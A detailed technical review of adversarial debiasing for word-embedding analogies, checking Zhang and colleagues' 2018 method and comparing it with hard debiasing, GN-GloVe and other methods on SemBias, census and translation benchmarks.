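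These figures hold for a plain gradient step. Zhang and colleagues used Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the step for each weight and averages over recent steps. Its steps can therefore point in a somewhat different direction, so the guarantee about the adversary's loss is only approximate.

### The analogy model

The predictor for analogies is tiny. It takes the vectors x₁, x₂ and x₃ of the first three words, from an embedding trained on Wikipedia, and does the usual arithmetic:

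v = x₂ + x₃ − x₁

It then subtracts part of the result:

ŷ = v − w(wᵀv)

Here wᵀv is the dot product of w and v. The predictor learns only the vector w, which has the same dimension as a word vector. If w has length 1, the formula removes the component of v along w completely. In general, it multiplies that component by 1 − ‖w‖² and leaves the rest of v unchanged. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (0.5, 0), the result is (0.45, 0.8), which keeps three quarters of the first coordinate.

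The adversary is just as simple. It learns a vector w₂ and guesses

ẑ = w₂ᵀŷ

The target is z = gᵀy, the projection of the correct answer on the gender direction. Zhang and colleagues don't state the two loss functions. *Adversarial Mitigation*, the guide to Fairlearn's open-source implementation of the method, also notes this omission. Fairlearn uses squared error for continuous targets, and the calculations below do the same.

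The training questions come from the Google analogy set. For brother : sister :: grandson : granddaughter, one step goes like this:

1. The predictor computes v = sister + grandson − brother and subtracts w(wᵀv) to get ŷ.
2. Its loss measures how far ŷ is from the vector for "granddaughter".
3. The adversary computes ẑ from ŷ, and its loss measures how far ẑ is from the projection of "granddaughter" on g.
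4. The adversary changes w₂ to lower its own loss.
5. The predictor changes w according to the update rule.

The set has no category for occupations, so training never includes a question like "he is to doctor as she is to ?". In most questions, z is the projection of a word like "Athens" or "greater". Training can affect "nurse" only through the w that the model learns from these other questions.

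Without an adversary, training does not push the model to subtract anything useful, so Zhang and colleagues expected w to be zero or point in some irrelevant direction. With an adversary, they expected w to end up close to g or −g. The sign makes no difference because w appears twice in the formula.

This method leaves the stored word vectors unchanged and learns only a transformation that the analogy model applies to its own output. Hard debiasing instead produces a new embedding that any other program can use. *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* (Kenna, 2021) adapts the adversarial method so that training updates the word vectors directly while an adversary predicts each word's gender projection. This version needs the original text. Kenna used Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, which gave a vocabulary of only 1,312 words.

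The difference is smaller than it sounds because the transformation is linear, so transforming v gives the same result as transforming x₁, x₂ and x₃ separately and then doing the arithmetic. Anyone could therefore apply the learned w to every word in the vocabulary and save the result as a debiased embedding. A more important difference from hard debiasing is that no words are exempt, so the formula applies to "queen" exactly as it does to "nurse".

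### Which w leaves the adversary nothing to use?

Zhang and colleagues' equations don't quite imply that w should be close to g, though it was natural for them to expect this. The following calculation isn't in their paper.

A linear adversary without a constant term has nothing to use when the average of zŷ over all the questions is zero. In that case its best strategy is to guess zero every time. Let m be the average of zv, so that m shows which directions of v go together with gender. The average of zŷ is then

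m − w(wᵀm)

This is zero only if w has length 1 and points along m or −m. The direction m generally differs from g because other features of the words correlate with gender.

In this example, the arithmetic gives exactly the right answer to four questions, so v = y. The first coordinate is gender, so g = (1, 0), and the second is how closely a word relates to home and family. The vector m is (1, 0.5), and the unit vector in that direction is about (0.89, 0.45).

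| v | z | Output with w = g | Output with w along m |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | (0, 0) | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | (0, −1) | (0.2, −0.4) |

With w = g, the outputs have no component along g, but the adversary can still use the second coordinate. Guessing ẑ = 1, 0, 0 and −1 reduces its average squared error from 1 to 0.5. With w along m, each output occurs once for a female word and once for a male one, so no adversary of any kind could do better than chance. These outputs still have a component of 0.2 or −0.2 along g.

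So removing the gender direction, the goal of hard debiasing, is different from making gender unpredictable, the goal of adversarial training. This may be one reason why the w that Zhang and colleagues obtained points only partly along g.

### What the propositions prove

Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions about the general scheme. Proposition 1 gives conditions under which the adversary ends up gaining nothing from ŷ:

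- The adversary's loss is convex in its own weights (shaped like a bowl) and concave in the predictor's weights (shaped like a dome).
- Some setting W₀ of the predictor's weights gives the same output for every input.
- Some setting U₀ of the adversary's weights ignores ŷ and is the best possible when the output is constant.
- Both models converge.

The proof bounds the adversary's final loss from above and below. It can't be higher than the loss with U₀, or the adversary would still be moving towards U₀. It also can't be lower than the loss with W₀, which makes the predictor's output constant, or the predictor would still be moving towards W₀. The adversary can't do better than U₀ against a constant output, so the two bounds are equal.

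Proposition 2 covers demographic parity. If an adversary that makes the best possible use of ŷ still has a loss equal to the entropy of z, which is the uncertainty about z before seeing anything, then ŷ and z are independent. For example, if half the cases are female and half male, the entropy is 1 bit. If ŷ, whatever its value, let the adversary guess z correctly 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty would be only 0.47 bits, and the best adversary would reach that lower loss.

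Proposition 3 applies the same argument to equality of odds, with an adversary that also receives y. The fairness propositions also hold for continuous variables.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the assumptions of Proposition 1 don't hold in most uses of neural networks. They don't check whether the assumptions hold for the analogy model, but its equations are simple enough to allow a check, and several of the assumptions fail.

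No value of w makes the analogy model's output the same for every question, because the formula changes v along only one direction. The paper's example of a constant output is a model with all its weights at zero, but the analogy model returns v unchanged when w = 0.

The adversary's loss isn't concave in w either. For a question with v = (1, 0) and z = 1, let w₂ = (1, 0) and w = (s, 0). The output is (1 − s², 0), the guess is 1 − s², and the squared error is s⁴. This error is 1 at s = −1 and s = 1, so if it were concave, it would be at least 1 at s = 0, but it is 0 there.

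The concavity condition is a problem for almost any model. Squared error and the usual loss for predicting categories are never negative, but a concave function that slopes anywhere will eventually fall below zero if one follows the slope downhill far enough. So if the weights can take any value, a loss that is never negative can be concave in them only if it doesn't depend on them. Proposition 1 could be useful only for weights confined to a limited region.

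Convergence is also doubtful. Once the update rule has removed the projection, what remains of ∇L_P is perpendicular to ∇L_A. Perpendicular vectors can't cancel each other, so with α above zero, the weights can stop changing only where both gradients are zero. In the four-question example, suppose w points along m and the adversary has settled on w₂ = 0 because the output no longer reveals gender. The adversary's loss then doesn't depend on w, so ∇L_A is zero and both the projection term and the α term vanish. Only ordinary training remains, and it shrinks w again because the correct answers have gender components. Gender then reappears in the output until the adversary detects it. Shrinking the step size can stop this cycle, but the rule itself still moves the weights away from the fair solution.

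The only point where both gradients are always zero is w = 0, where the model does no debiasing, so a model that starts there never learns. Near zero, the effect of w on the output is proportional to the square of its length. A w of length 0.01 removes only 0.01% of the component along it, so a model that starts very close to zero learns slowly at first. Random starting weights of a reasonable size avoid both problems.

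The last limit is that the analogy adversary can only compute a weighted sum, while Proposition 2 needs the best possible adversary. Zhang and colleagues note that if the adversary is linear, the argument shows only that ŷ has no linear relationship with z, so ŷ can still depend heavily on z. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a variable spread evenly between −1 and 1, whose correlation with its own square is zero. If z were such a variable and the output contained z², a linear adversary could not use it to predict z, even though the output would reveal exactly how gendered the answer is, but not in which direction.

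Zhang and colleagues leave open whether complex predictors need complex adversaries when the variables are continuous. They could not answer this with their own predictor because it is too simple.

### Unstable training

Zhang and colleagues call their method "hard to get right and often touchy", because the wrong settings quickly make training diverge. In their experiment on census data, training often got stuck in poor solutions that were closer to demographic parity than to equality of odds. They reduced this problem by raising α as √t, where t is the step count, and lowering the step size η in proportion to 1/t. The term that opposes the adversary then grows relative to the other terms, but its effect per step, αη, still shrinks towards zero.

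With these settings, a model predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 came close to equality of odds between women and men. Its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The false negative rate went from 44.9% to 44.6% for women and from 36.7% to 43.5% for men. Neither remaining difference between women and men was statistically significant. But much of the equality came from extra mistakes. The number of women wrongly predicted to have a high income rose from 120 to 313, while the number correctly predicted to have one rose only from 325 to 327.

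Other teams have also found such training hard to control. Fairlearn's guide applies the method to the same census data, aiming for demographic parity. With mostly default settings, the model gave the same prediction to 98% of women and 48% of men. After tuning, which included the √t schedule, the shares were 74% and 87%. Accuracy was 80%, not much better than the roughly 76% from predicting a low income for everyone.

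Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest comparison, *FFB*, with 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. Strengthening the fairness term reliably made predictions fairer for most methods, but results for adversarial debiasing were scattered across the whole range of accuracy and fairness. These results show that this family of methods is unstable. They don't test Zhang and colleagues' exact rule, because Han and colleagues used gradient reversal, which opposes the adversary but omits the projection term.

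In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked on a live system that flags content for breaking a product policy. The system wrongly flagged content from one group of users 1.44 times as often as content from others. An adversary reduced this ratio to 1.04, but training was sometimes unstable. The Google team, which included an author of the 2017 work on adversarial training, then replaced the adversary with a direct penalty on the correlation between the system's output and group membership. The penalty reduced the ratio to 1.05 and made training more reliable.

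The same shortcut should work for analogies. A linear adversary detects only linear relationships, and measuring these doesn't require training a second model. The w that leaves no linear relationship for the adversary to detect is the unit vector along m, which can be computed in one pass through the questions. Later erasure methods also calculate their transformations directly.

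## What did adversarial training change in the completions?

Zhang and colleagues report the vector w that their predictor learned and its top answers to one question, "he is to she as doctor is to ?". Adding the adversary moved w closer to the gender direction, but the two still differed considerably. Most of the answers changed from words like "nanny" and "maid" to medical words like "surgeon", but "nurse" ranked first with and without the adversary.

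### How far w turned

The predictor learns only the vector w, and it outputs v − w(wᵀv) instead of the usual sum v. Zhang and colleagues report the length of w and its dot product with the gender direction g when training with and without the adversary. The other rows below aren't in their paper but follow from those two figures. The last column shows full projection, where w equals g.

| | Without adversary | With adversary | Full projection |
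|---|---|---|---|
| wᵀg | 0.08 | 0.55 | 1 |
| ‖w‖ | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Angle between w and g | 84° | 55° | 0° |
| Share of v's component along w that the model removes | 67% | 92% | 100% |
| Share of a pure gender offset that stays along g | 99% | 70% | 0% |

The angle comes from the cosine, which is 0.55 / 0.96 ≈ 0.57 with the adversary. The last row covers the case where v is g itself, a step that changes only gender. The output is then g − 0.55w, and its component along g is 1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70.

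The adversary clearly had an effect. In a space of 100 to 300 dimensions, a common size for word vectors, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of 0.06 to 0.1. Without the adversary, w has a cosine of 0.10 with g, so it is about as related to gender as a random direction. The cosine with the adversary is 0.57, which is too large to be explained by chance.

Zhang and colleagues expected w to be "something close to g" and write that it was, which is generous given the 55-degree angle between the two vectors. Only a third of w's squared length lies along g, and the rest lies in directions they don't identify. They also overstate the result in their introduction, where they describe the meaning of the protected variable as removed from the embeddings, because the transformation keeps 70% of a pure gender offset. Training longer to bring w up to length 1 would barely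 help, because the transformation would still keep 67% at the same angle.

The 70% applies only when v is pure gender. Let h be the direction of the part of w that is perpendicular to g, so that w ≈ 0.55g + 0.79h. For any v, the gender component of the output is then

g · ŷ ≈ 0.70 (g · v) − 0.43 (h · v)

If v has a component of 1 along g and 1 along h, only 0.27 of the gender component remains. If its component along h is −1 instead, the gender component grows to 1.13. So the model can remove much more than 30% of the gender component from some questions and increase it in others, depending on what h represents.

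Hiding gender from the adversary can require removing other features correlated with it, so w can differ from g even when training succeeds. The 55-degree angle could therefore be the right solution, or it could mean that training stopped too early or that the adversary was too weak. The adversary's final loss would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it for the analogy model.

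The result without the adversary is also a little odd. They expected w to be zero or useless, but the learned w has length 0.82, which removes two thirds of whatever lies along it. The sum of three word vectors may be mostly noise in some directions, so that shrinking it there brings the output closer to the correct answers. Or w may have kept much of its random starting value. Either way, the model without an adversary differs slightly from ordinary analogy arithmetic.

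### The doctor question

These are the completions that Zhang and colleagues printed for he : she :: doctor : ?, with their "similarity" scores:

| Rank | Before debiasing | Score | After debiasing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nurse | 1.0121 | nurse | 0.7056 |
| 2 | nanny | 0.9035 | obstetrician | 0.6861 |
| 3 | fiancée | 0.8700 | pediatrician | 0.6447 |
| 4 | maid | 0.8674 | dentist | 0.6367 |
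| 5 | fiancé | 0.8617 | surgeon | 0.6303 |
| 6 | mother | 0.8612 | physician | 0.6254 |
| 7 | fiance | 0.8611 | cardiologist | 0.6088 |
| 8 | dentist | 0.8569 | pharmacist | 0.6081 |
| 9 | woman | 0.8564 | hospital | 0.5969 |

Only "nurse" and "dentist" appear in both lists. Debiasing replaced the other seven words, none of them related to medicine, with seven medical ones. "Mother" and "woman" are poor answers to a question about doctors, though they are female by definition and so aren't stereotypes in the way that "nurse" is. Their presence in the original list suggests that the step from "he" to "she" outweighed the meaning of "doctor" in the sum. After debiasing, "doctor" seems to have much more influence on the result.

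Zhang and colleagues don't give a third list, of the words closest to "doctor" alone, which would have made the change easier to interpret. If it matched the debiased list, the step from he to she would no longer affect the completions. If obstetrician and pediatrician ranked lower in it, their high places after debiasing might be a remaining effect of gender.

They do address "nurse", in a footnote. In these vectors, nurse is the nearest neighbour of doctor, and they write that "no amount of debiasing will change this". (The footnote places nurse second, although it is first in the table. An earlier version of the table may have included "doctor" itself.)

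The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A model that ignored gender completely would answer the doctor question with doctor's nearest neighbour, which here is nurse. It would give the same answer to the swapped question, "she is to he as doctor is to ?", but Zhang and colleagues don't report the result of this easy check. Their claim about "no amount of debiasing" is too broad. It holds for a method that only cancels the step from he to she, but a method that changes the vectors of doctor and nurse, as hard debiasing can, may also change which word is nearest to doctor.

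Nurse's first score is above 1, so it can't be a cosine. Zhang and colleagues don't define their "similarity", but it may be the dot product of a word's vector with the model's output, without rescaling the output to length 1. With the plain arithmetic and word vectors of length 1, that score would be the word's cosine with doctor, plus its cosine with she, minus its cosine with he, which can exceed 1. For example, cosines of 0.75, 0.66 and 0.40 would give 1.01.

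The score for "nurse" fell from 1.01 to 0.71 after debiasing. If the scores are dot products, this may only mean that the debiased output is a shorter vector, which would lower the scores of all words. The vector's length doesn't affect the ratio between two scores in the same list, and by that measure the lead of "nurse" over the runner-up shrank from 12% to 3%.

If each list contains the nine highest-scoring words and both use the same kind of score, adversarial training lowered the score of "nurse" more than that of "surgeon", as one would hope, but "nurse" started so far ahead that it stayed first. "Nurse" lost 0.31 and "dentist" lost 0.22. "Surgeon" isn't in the first list, so its score there must have been below the 0.8564 of "woman" in ninth place, which means it lost at most 0.23.

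The drop in the score for "dentist" is harder to explain as a gender effect. If w captured only gender, a word with no strong link to either sex should have kept nearly all of its score, but "dentist" lost a quarter of its score. Perhaps "dentist" leans female in these vectors, or perhaps the part of w outside g also affects medical words.

### What Zhang and colleagues didn't measure

Apart from the doctor table, Zhang and colleagues' only evidence that debiasing worked on analogies is one sentence. In it, they write that gendered analogies such as man : woman :: he : she "are still preserved" and that "many biased analogies go away". They don't say how many biased analogies there were, how many disappeared or how they decided that an analogy was biased.

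Zhang and colleagues summarize their results more confidently than this. In the paper's conclusion, they describe the debiased models as performing "extremely well" on their tasks. Their abstract on Google's research site goes further, describing embeddings that are "still quite useful" for analogies and predictions that bias doesn't affect. They are more careful in a footnote to the paper, where they warn that "debias" may not be quite the right word because some bias may remain.

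Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy, either overall or on the family questions. It would have been the easiest thing to measure, since every question in the Google analogy set has a correct answer. Comparing overall accuracy with and without the adversary would show whether debiasing harmed the model in general. The same comparison on the family questions would show whether the model could still complete valid gendered analogies. The paper also doesn't mention setting aside any questions for testing.

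The one preserved analogy that the paper names is a weak test because both of its pairs, man/woman and he/she, are among the ten that define the gender direction. Less central pairs, such as nephew/niece, would have been a harder test.

Counting stereotyped completions would have taken more work, but Bolukbasi and colleagues had already shown how to do it with crowd workers. Zhang and colleagues could have run the same test on their own vectors by applying the learned transformation to every word.

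The paper also doesn't compare its model with any other method. The most useful comparison would have been with the same predictor, with w set to g by hand. This requires no adversary or training, and it removes the gender direction completely. If it gave the same list for doctor, or a better one, the adversary would have added nothing to the completions. The paper also doesn't report the value of α for this experiment or whether w came out the same from different starting points, which matters for a method the paper itself calls touchy.

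Their census experiment, by contrast, came with error counts and significance tests. The analogy experiment was more of a demonstration.

Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, point out that the 2018 work offers examples but no evidence of a systematic reduction in bias across the analogy model. They suggest that datasets for testing gender bias may have been too scarce at the time. That could explain why the 2018 work doesn't count stereotypes, but not why it gives no accuracy figures. One of their examples of improvement is a lower likelihood of choosing "nurse" as the female equivalent of "doctor". However, the printed scores aren't probabilities, and a model that returns its top word would choose "nurse" with or without adversarial training.

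### Repeating the experiment with other vectors

Choenni, Filtenborg and colleagues, a group of students, rebuilt the analogy experiment and ran it on word2vec vectors trained on Google News, GloVe vectors, and Wikipedia2Vec vectors trained on Wikipedia. For each set, they trained one model with the adversary and one without, and searched for the best training settings. They published this example from the GloVe vectors for the analogy he : director :: she : ?

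| Rank | Before debiasing | Score | After debiasing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | assistant | 0.642 | co-director | 0.571 |
| 2 | julie | 0.635 | co-artistic | 0.483 |
| 3 | executive | 0.629 | president/creative | 0.474 |
| 4 | coordinator | 0.625 | co-ordinator | 0.468 |
| 5 | associate | 0.623 | chairwoman | 0.463 |
| 6 | susan | 0.616 | debra | 0.458 |
| 7 | directors | 0.608 | coordinator | 0.453 |
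| 8 | jennifer | 0.605 | choreographer | 0.452 |
| 9 | directed | 0.599 | kathryn | 0.450 |

The top answer improved, because an assistant usually ranks below a director, while a co-director shares the job. The top answer's lead over the runner-up also grew from 1% to 18%.

The other answers for "director" show that plenty of gender association remains. Three of the original nine answers were women's first names, and two of the new ones, Debra and Kathryn, are too. "Chairwoman", which is female by definition, entered the list only after debiasing.

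Something besides gender seems to have changed. The original list contains common words like "executive", "associate" and "directed", while the new one contains rare terms like "co-artistic" and "president/creative", which looks like a fragment of a job title. A gender adjustment alone wouldn't obviously favour rare words. The transformation may also have removed a feature related to word frequency, which would fit a w that lies mostly outside the gender direction. But Choenni and colleagues don't give the w for this model, so this is a guess.

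This is another example that the method can change completions on vectors other than the original ones, and that the change can be useful even when it is incomplete. It isn't a measurement, though. Choenni and colleagues mention quantitative evaluations, but their project description doesn't include the results.

Choenni and colleagues write that the 2018 experiment used word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the experiment, write that they used embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and their account should take precedence. Hard debiasing replaced "nurse" with "physician" on Google News vectors, while adversarial training kept "nurse" on what were apparently Wikipedia vectors. These results don't show that hard debiasing works better, because the two sets of vectors may have different nearest neighbours for "doctor".

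Two related projects changed the word vectors and evaluated them in other ways. Kenna tested whether words still cluster by gender, not how they complete analogies. *Adversarial Approaches to Debiasing Word Embeddings*, a Stanford project, tried two adversaries. One identifies a vector's gender bias. The other also completes analogies, but the model that edits the vectors is trained to defeat only its gender guesses. This is a sensible way to protect the analogies, because the editing model is never rewarded for making the adversary worse at them. The project's summary reports preliminary success with both adversaries in removing bias from common job words, as measured by WEAT, but gives no figures for analogies.

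### A larger test, in translation

The best measurements of the same training rule come from machine translation. Fleisig and Fellbaum applied the rule while training T5, a text-to-text language model, to translate English into French and German. They computed a gender direction from T5's internal vectors for ten male-female word pairs, and trained the adversary to predict a sentence's projection onto that direction. As with the analogies, the adversary received only the model's output, so the aim was demographic parity.

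They then tested the translations on WinoMT, a set of sentences about people in various occupations, such as female doctors and male nurses. These are the results without and with the adversary:

| | French, without | French, with | German, without | German, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in F-score between sentences about men and about women | 18.8 | 2.7 | 27.5 | 2.4 |
| People translated with the correct gender | 53.5% | 64.9% | 53.7% | 72.7% |
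| Gap in accuracy between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped roles | 15.3 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| Translation quality (BLEU, higher is better) | 30.7 | 29.2 | 28.4 | 31.5 |

The gap between men and women almost disappeared in both languages, and translation quality changed little. This is much stronger evidence that the training rule can reduce a gender difference than anything in the analogy experiment.

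The third row, which is the closest to the question of doctors and nurses, is less encouraging. The gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped roles shrank by about 40% in French but grew from 1.5 to 7.3 points in German. A model can therefore treat women and men more equally overall while relying more on stereotypes about their jobs.

Fleisig and Fellbaum also tried a much simpler protected variable, set to 1 if a sentence contained a feminine pronoun, −1 for a masculine one and 0 for both. The gender direction narrowed the gap between men and women more than the pronoun version, which left gaps of 4.8 points in French and 10 in German. But in German the pronoun version translated more people with the correct gender (78.9%) and reduced the stereotype gap to 0.8 points instead of widening it. In French it left the stereotype gap almost unchanged at 14.9 points. So the gender direction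 isn't always the better target for an adversary.

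## Can stereotyped analogies be removed while valid ones are kept?

Several later methods come close to removing stereotyped analogies while keeping valid ones, at least on SemBias, a test built for this purpose. They all use word lists or dictionaries to decide which words may keep their gender. The 2018 adversarial training method uses neither, and its objective does not distinguish the gender in "queen" from the gender in "nurse".

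### The conflict in the adversarial objective

Demographic parity requires that the output contain no information about z, the gender component of the correct answer. An output that identifies queen rather than king contains that information, so a model that fully met the objective could not distinguish the two words.

In the earlier two-number vectors, the first number is gender and the second is royalty, with king = (1, 1) and queen = (−1, 1). For "he is to she as king is to ?", plain arithmetic gives (−1, 1), which is queen. Removing the gender coordinate leaves (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with both king and queen. The trained 2018 model keeps 70% of a pure gender offset. If the same share of the gender coordinate is kept here, the output is (−0.7, 1), which has a cosine of 0.98 with queen and 0.17 with king.

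Queen ranks first by a wide margin, but an adversary could divide the first coordinate by 0.7 and recover z exactly. The survival of man : woman :: he : she probably means that training removed only part of what Zhang and colleagues' objective was meant to remove, though they present it as a success.

Partial removal doesn't separate valid analogies from stereotyped ones either. Suppose the vocabulary also contains a neutral word for each question: monarch = (0, 1) for royalty and physician = (0, 1) for medicine, where the second coordinate now stands for the subject. Let doctor = (0.2, 1) and nurse = (−0.6, 1). The nearest word then depends on how much of the gender coordinate the model keeps:

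| Share kept | he : she :: king : ? | he : she :: doctor : ? |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | queen | nurse |
| 30% | monarch | nurse |
| 0% | monarch | physician |

No row has both queen and physician. Queen beats monarch only if the output keeps more than 41% of the gender step, while nurse beats physician above just 15%. The more gendered a word is, the more of the gender step the output has to keep to land closer to that word than to a neutral rival. These numbers are invented, and queen would do better without a rival like monarch, but a method that shrinks gender equally for every question can lose a valid answer like queen before it removes a stereotyped one like nurse.

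Equality of odds doesn't solve this problem, because z depends only on the correct answer. For example, z is the same for every question whose answer is "queen". Every model therefore satisfies the condition, even one that always outputs "nurse".

One cannot determine from the correct answer or its gender component whether that gender is legitimate. One could show the adversary only questions whose answers ought to be neutral, but somebody would have to decide which answers those are. That would bring back the long word list that Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

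### Why total accuracy hides the loss

Researchers usually check that debiasing did no harm by measuring accuracy on a general analogy test, such as the Google set. Few questions in that set are about gender, so overall accuracy barely changes even if debiasing damages gendered words.

*Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) shows that an overall analogy score can hide the loss of valid gender analogies. GloVe vectors scored 70.8% on the Google analogy questions both before and after hard debiasing, but their success rate on a small set of valid gender pairs in the paper's own test fell from 57.5% to 25%.

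### The SemBias test

Zhao and colleagues' test, SemBias, has 440 instances. Each contains four word pairs:

- a definitional pair, such as waiter and waitress
- a stereotyped pair, such as doctor and nurse
- two unrelated pairs, such as dog and cat, or cup and lid

The program picks the pair (a, b) with the highest cos(he − she, a − b), which is the pair whose difference is closest in direction to the difference between "he" and "she". With good vectors, the definitional pair should score highest. Picking at random would give 25% definitional, 25% stereotyped and 50% unrelated pairs.

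The 440 instances combine each of 22 definitional pairs with each of 20 stereotyped ones. Zhao and colleagues kept two of the definitional pairs out of the word lists they used to train their method. The 40 instances with these two pairs form a held-out set, which tests whether a method works on gendered words it was not trained on.

Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, give these results for GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia:

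| | Definitional, all 440 | Stereotyped, all 440 | Definitional, held-out 40 | Stereotyped, held-out 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 57.5% | 20% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 84.1% | 9.5% | 25% | 47.5% |

After hard debiasing, the definitional pair's wins rose from 330 to 360 on 400 of the test instances but fell from 23 to 10 on the 40 held-out instances. Hard debiasing looks mildly helpful over the whole test because the larger group's gain outweighs the held-out group's loss.

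The exempt list probably explains the difference. Hard debiasing removes the gender component from every word that isn't on the list, even if the word belongs to a valid pair. Zhao and colleagues held the two pairs out of their own lists rather than the 2016 list, which also has large gaps. In *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020) tested the type of classifier that extends the 2016 list, and it recognized only 59% of 352 gendered words.

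### How reliable are the held-out scores?

The 47.5% for stereotyped pairs is doubtful. Zhao and colleagues had published the same figures with the last two categories swapped, giving 27.5% stereotyped and 47.5% unrelated. On the full test, they report 6.4% stereotyped and 9.5% unrelated, and Kumar and colleagues repeat this version. Presumably one of the two original papers mixed up its columns.

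The geometry supports Zhao and colleagues' version. If none of the words in the four pairs is exempt from hard debiasing, every pair scores zero afterwards, apart from rounding errors, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Arbitrary choices should give about 25%, 25% and 50%, close to the 25%, 27.5% and 47.5% that Zhao and colleagues report. On this reading, hard debiasing erased the valid analogies in the held-out set but didn't strengthen stereotypes.

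The sample is also smaller than it looks. The 40 instances contain only two definitional pairs, each used 20 times, so a small change in one pair's vectors can flip up to 20 results at once. Three other teams reran hard debiasing on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia while testing methods of their own:

- Shin, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*
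- Ding, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Word Embeddings via Causal Inference*
- Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues (2022), in *Iterative Adversarial Removal of Gender Bias in Pretrained Word Embeddings*

Their scores for hard-debiased GloVe vary widely:

| Source | Definitional, all 440 | Definitional, held-out 40 | Stereotyped, held-out 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 84.1% | 25% | 27.5% |
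| Shin and colleagues | 88.0% | 50% | 32.5% |
| Ding and colleagues | 82.5% | 32.5% | not given |
| Gaci and colleagues | 76.4% | 2.5% | 62.5% |

All four held-out definitional scores are below the original vectors' 57.5%, so the loss seems real. It could range from a few instances to nearly all of them.

Hard debiasing did worse still in other languages. Shin and colleagues ran Spanish and Korean versions of SemBias on FastText vectors. The definitional score fell from 71.0% to 41.8% in Spanish and from 80.4% to 41.4% in Korean, while the stereotyped score rose from 17.4% to 27.6% and from 7.5% to 15.3%. (On the smaller Korean subset, though, the definitional score rose from 76.3% to 89.2%.)

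### Methods that treat valid gender separately

Later methods try to protect valid gender more deliberately. These are the SemBias scores for four of them, all using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia:

| Method | Definitional, all 440 | Stereotyped, all 440 | Definitional, held-out 40 | Stereotyped, held-out 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 10.9% | 57.5% | 20% |
| GN-GloVe (Zhao and colleagues) | 97.7% | 1.4% | 75% | 15% |
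| Gender-preserving debiasing (Kaneko and Bollegala) | 84.3% | 8.0% | 65% | 15% |
| RAN-Debias (Kumar and colleagues) | 92.8% | 1.1% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Iterative adversarial removal (Gaci and colleagues) | 95.5% | 0.9% | 100% | 0% |

The held-out scores for RAN-Debias come from Gaci and colleagues.

### GN-GloVe: a separate coordinate for gender

GN-GloVe ("gender-neutral GloVe") trains new vectors from scratch and reserves the last coordinate for gender. Zhao and colleagues first use definitions in WordNet, a lexical database, to sort the vocabulary into male, female and neutral words. Training then minimizes

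J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is GloVe's usual loss. J_D pushes male and female words apart on the gender coordinate. J_E keeps gender out of the other coordinates of neutral words:

J_E = Σ (v · w)²

The sum runs over the neutral words. Here w is a word's vector without its gender coordinate, and v is the average difference between paired male and female words in the remaining coordinates.

Gender-neutral words keep some of their stereotypes after debiasing. For example, "doctor" and "housekeeper" still lean in opposite directions on the gender coordinate. A program can leave out that coordinate, but this also removes the valid gender information stored there.

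The SemBias score of 97.7% (430 of 440) overstates how well the method handles words outside its training lists. The method answered all 400 instances correctly when the pairs' words were in those lists, but only 30 of the 40 held-out instances. The stereotyped pair ranked first in six of the held-out instances, compared with eight for ordinary GloVe.

A method can also improve its SemBias score by exaggerating valid gender differences. Only one of the four pairs is chosen, so moving waiter and waitress further apart along he − she can stop doctor and nurse from being chosen even if the stereotype stays as strong as before. Zhao and colleagues' other measurements suggest that this happened to some extent. The average projection of occupations on the he − she direction was 0.080 in GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe left more gender in occupation words than hard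 debiasing did, but scored much better on SemBias.

Accuracy fell slightly, from 70.8% to 68.9% on the Google analogies and from 45.8% to 43.7% on the MSR analogies. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity improved on five of six tests. The larger drawback is that GN-GloVe needs the original text, so it can't repair an existing embedding.

### Gender-preserving debiasing: four classes of words

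Kaneko and Bollegala's method works on finished vectors. It divides words into four classes instead of two:

- feminine words (223)
- masculine words (223)
- neutral words (1,031, chosen by two annotators from the 3,000 most frequent English words)
- stereotyped words (166 professions from the 2016 study)

The extra class matters because not every gender association is unfair. Kaneko and Bollegala give the examples of "beard" and "bikini", whose gender associations could help a system recommend products.

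The method trains an autoencoder, a network that encodes each vector and then tries to reconstruct the original from the code. The code becomes the debiased vector. Training minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

L = λ_f L_f + λ_m L_m + λ_g L_g + λ_r L_r

L_f and L_m are low when small networks can recognize feminine and masculine words from their codes. L_g penalizes any gender component in neutral and stereotyped words. L_r penalizes reconstruction errors. Because the encoder applies the same function to every word, it also changes the embeddings of words that are not on any of the four lists.

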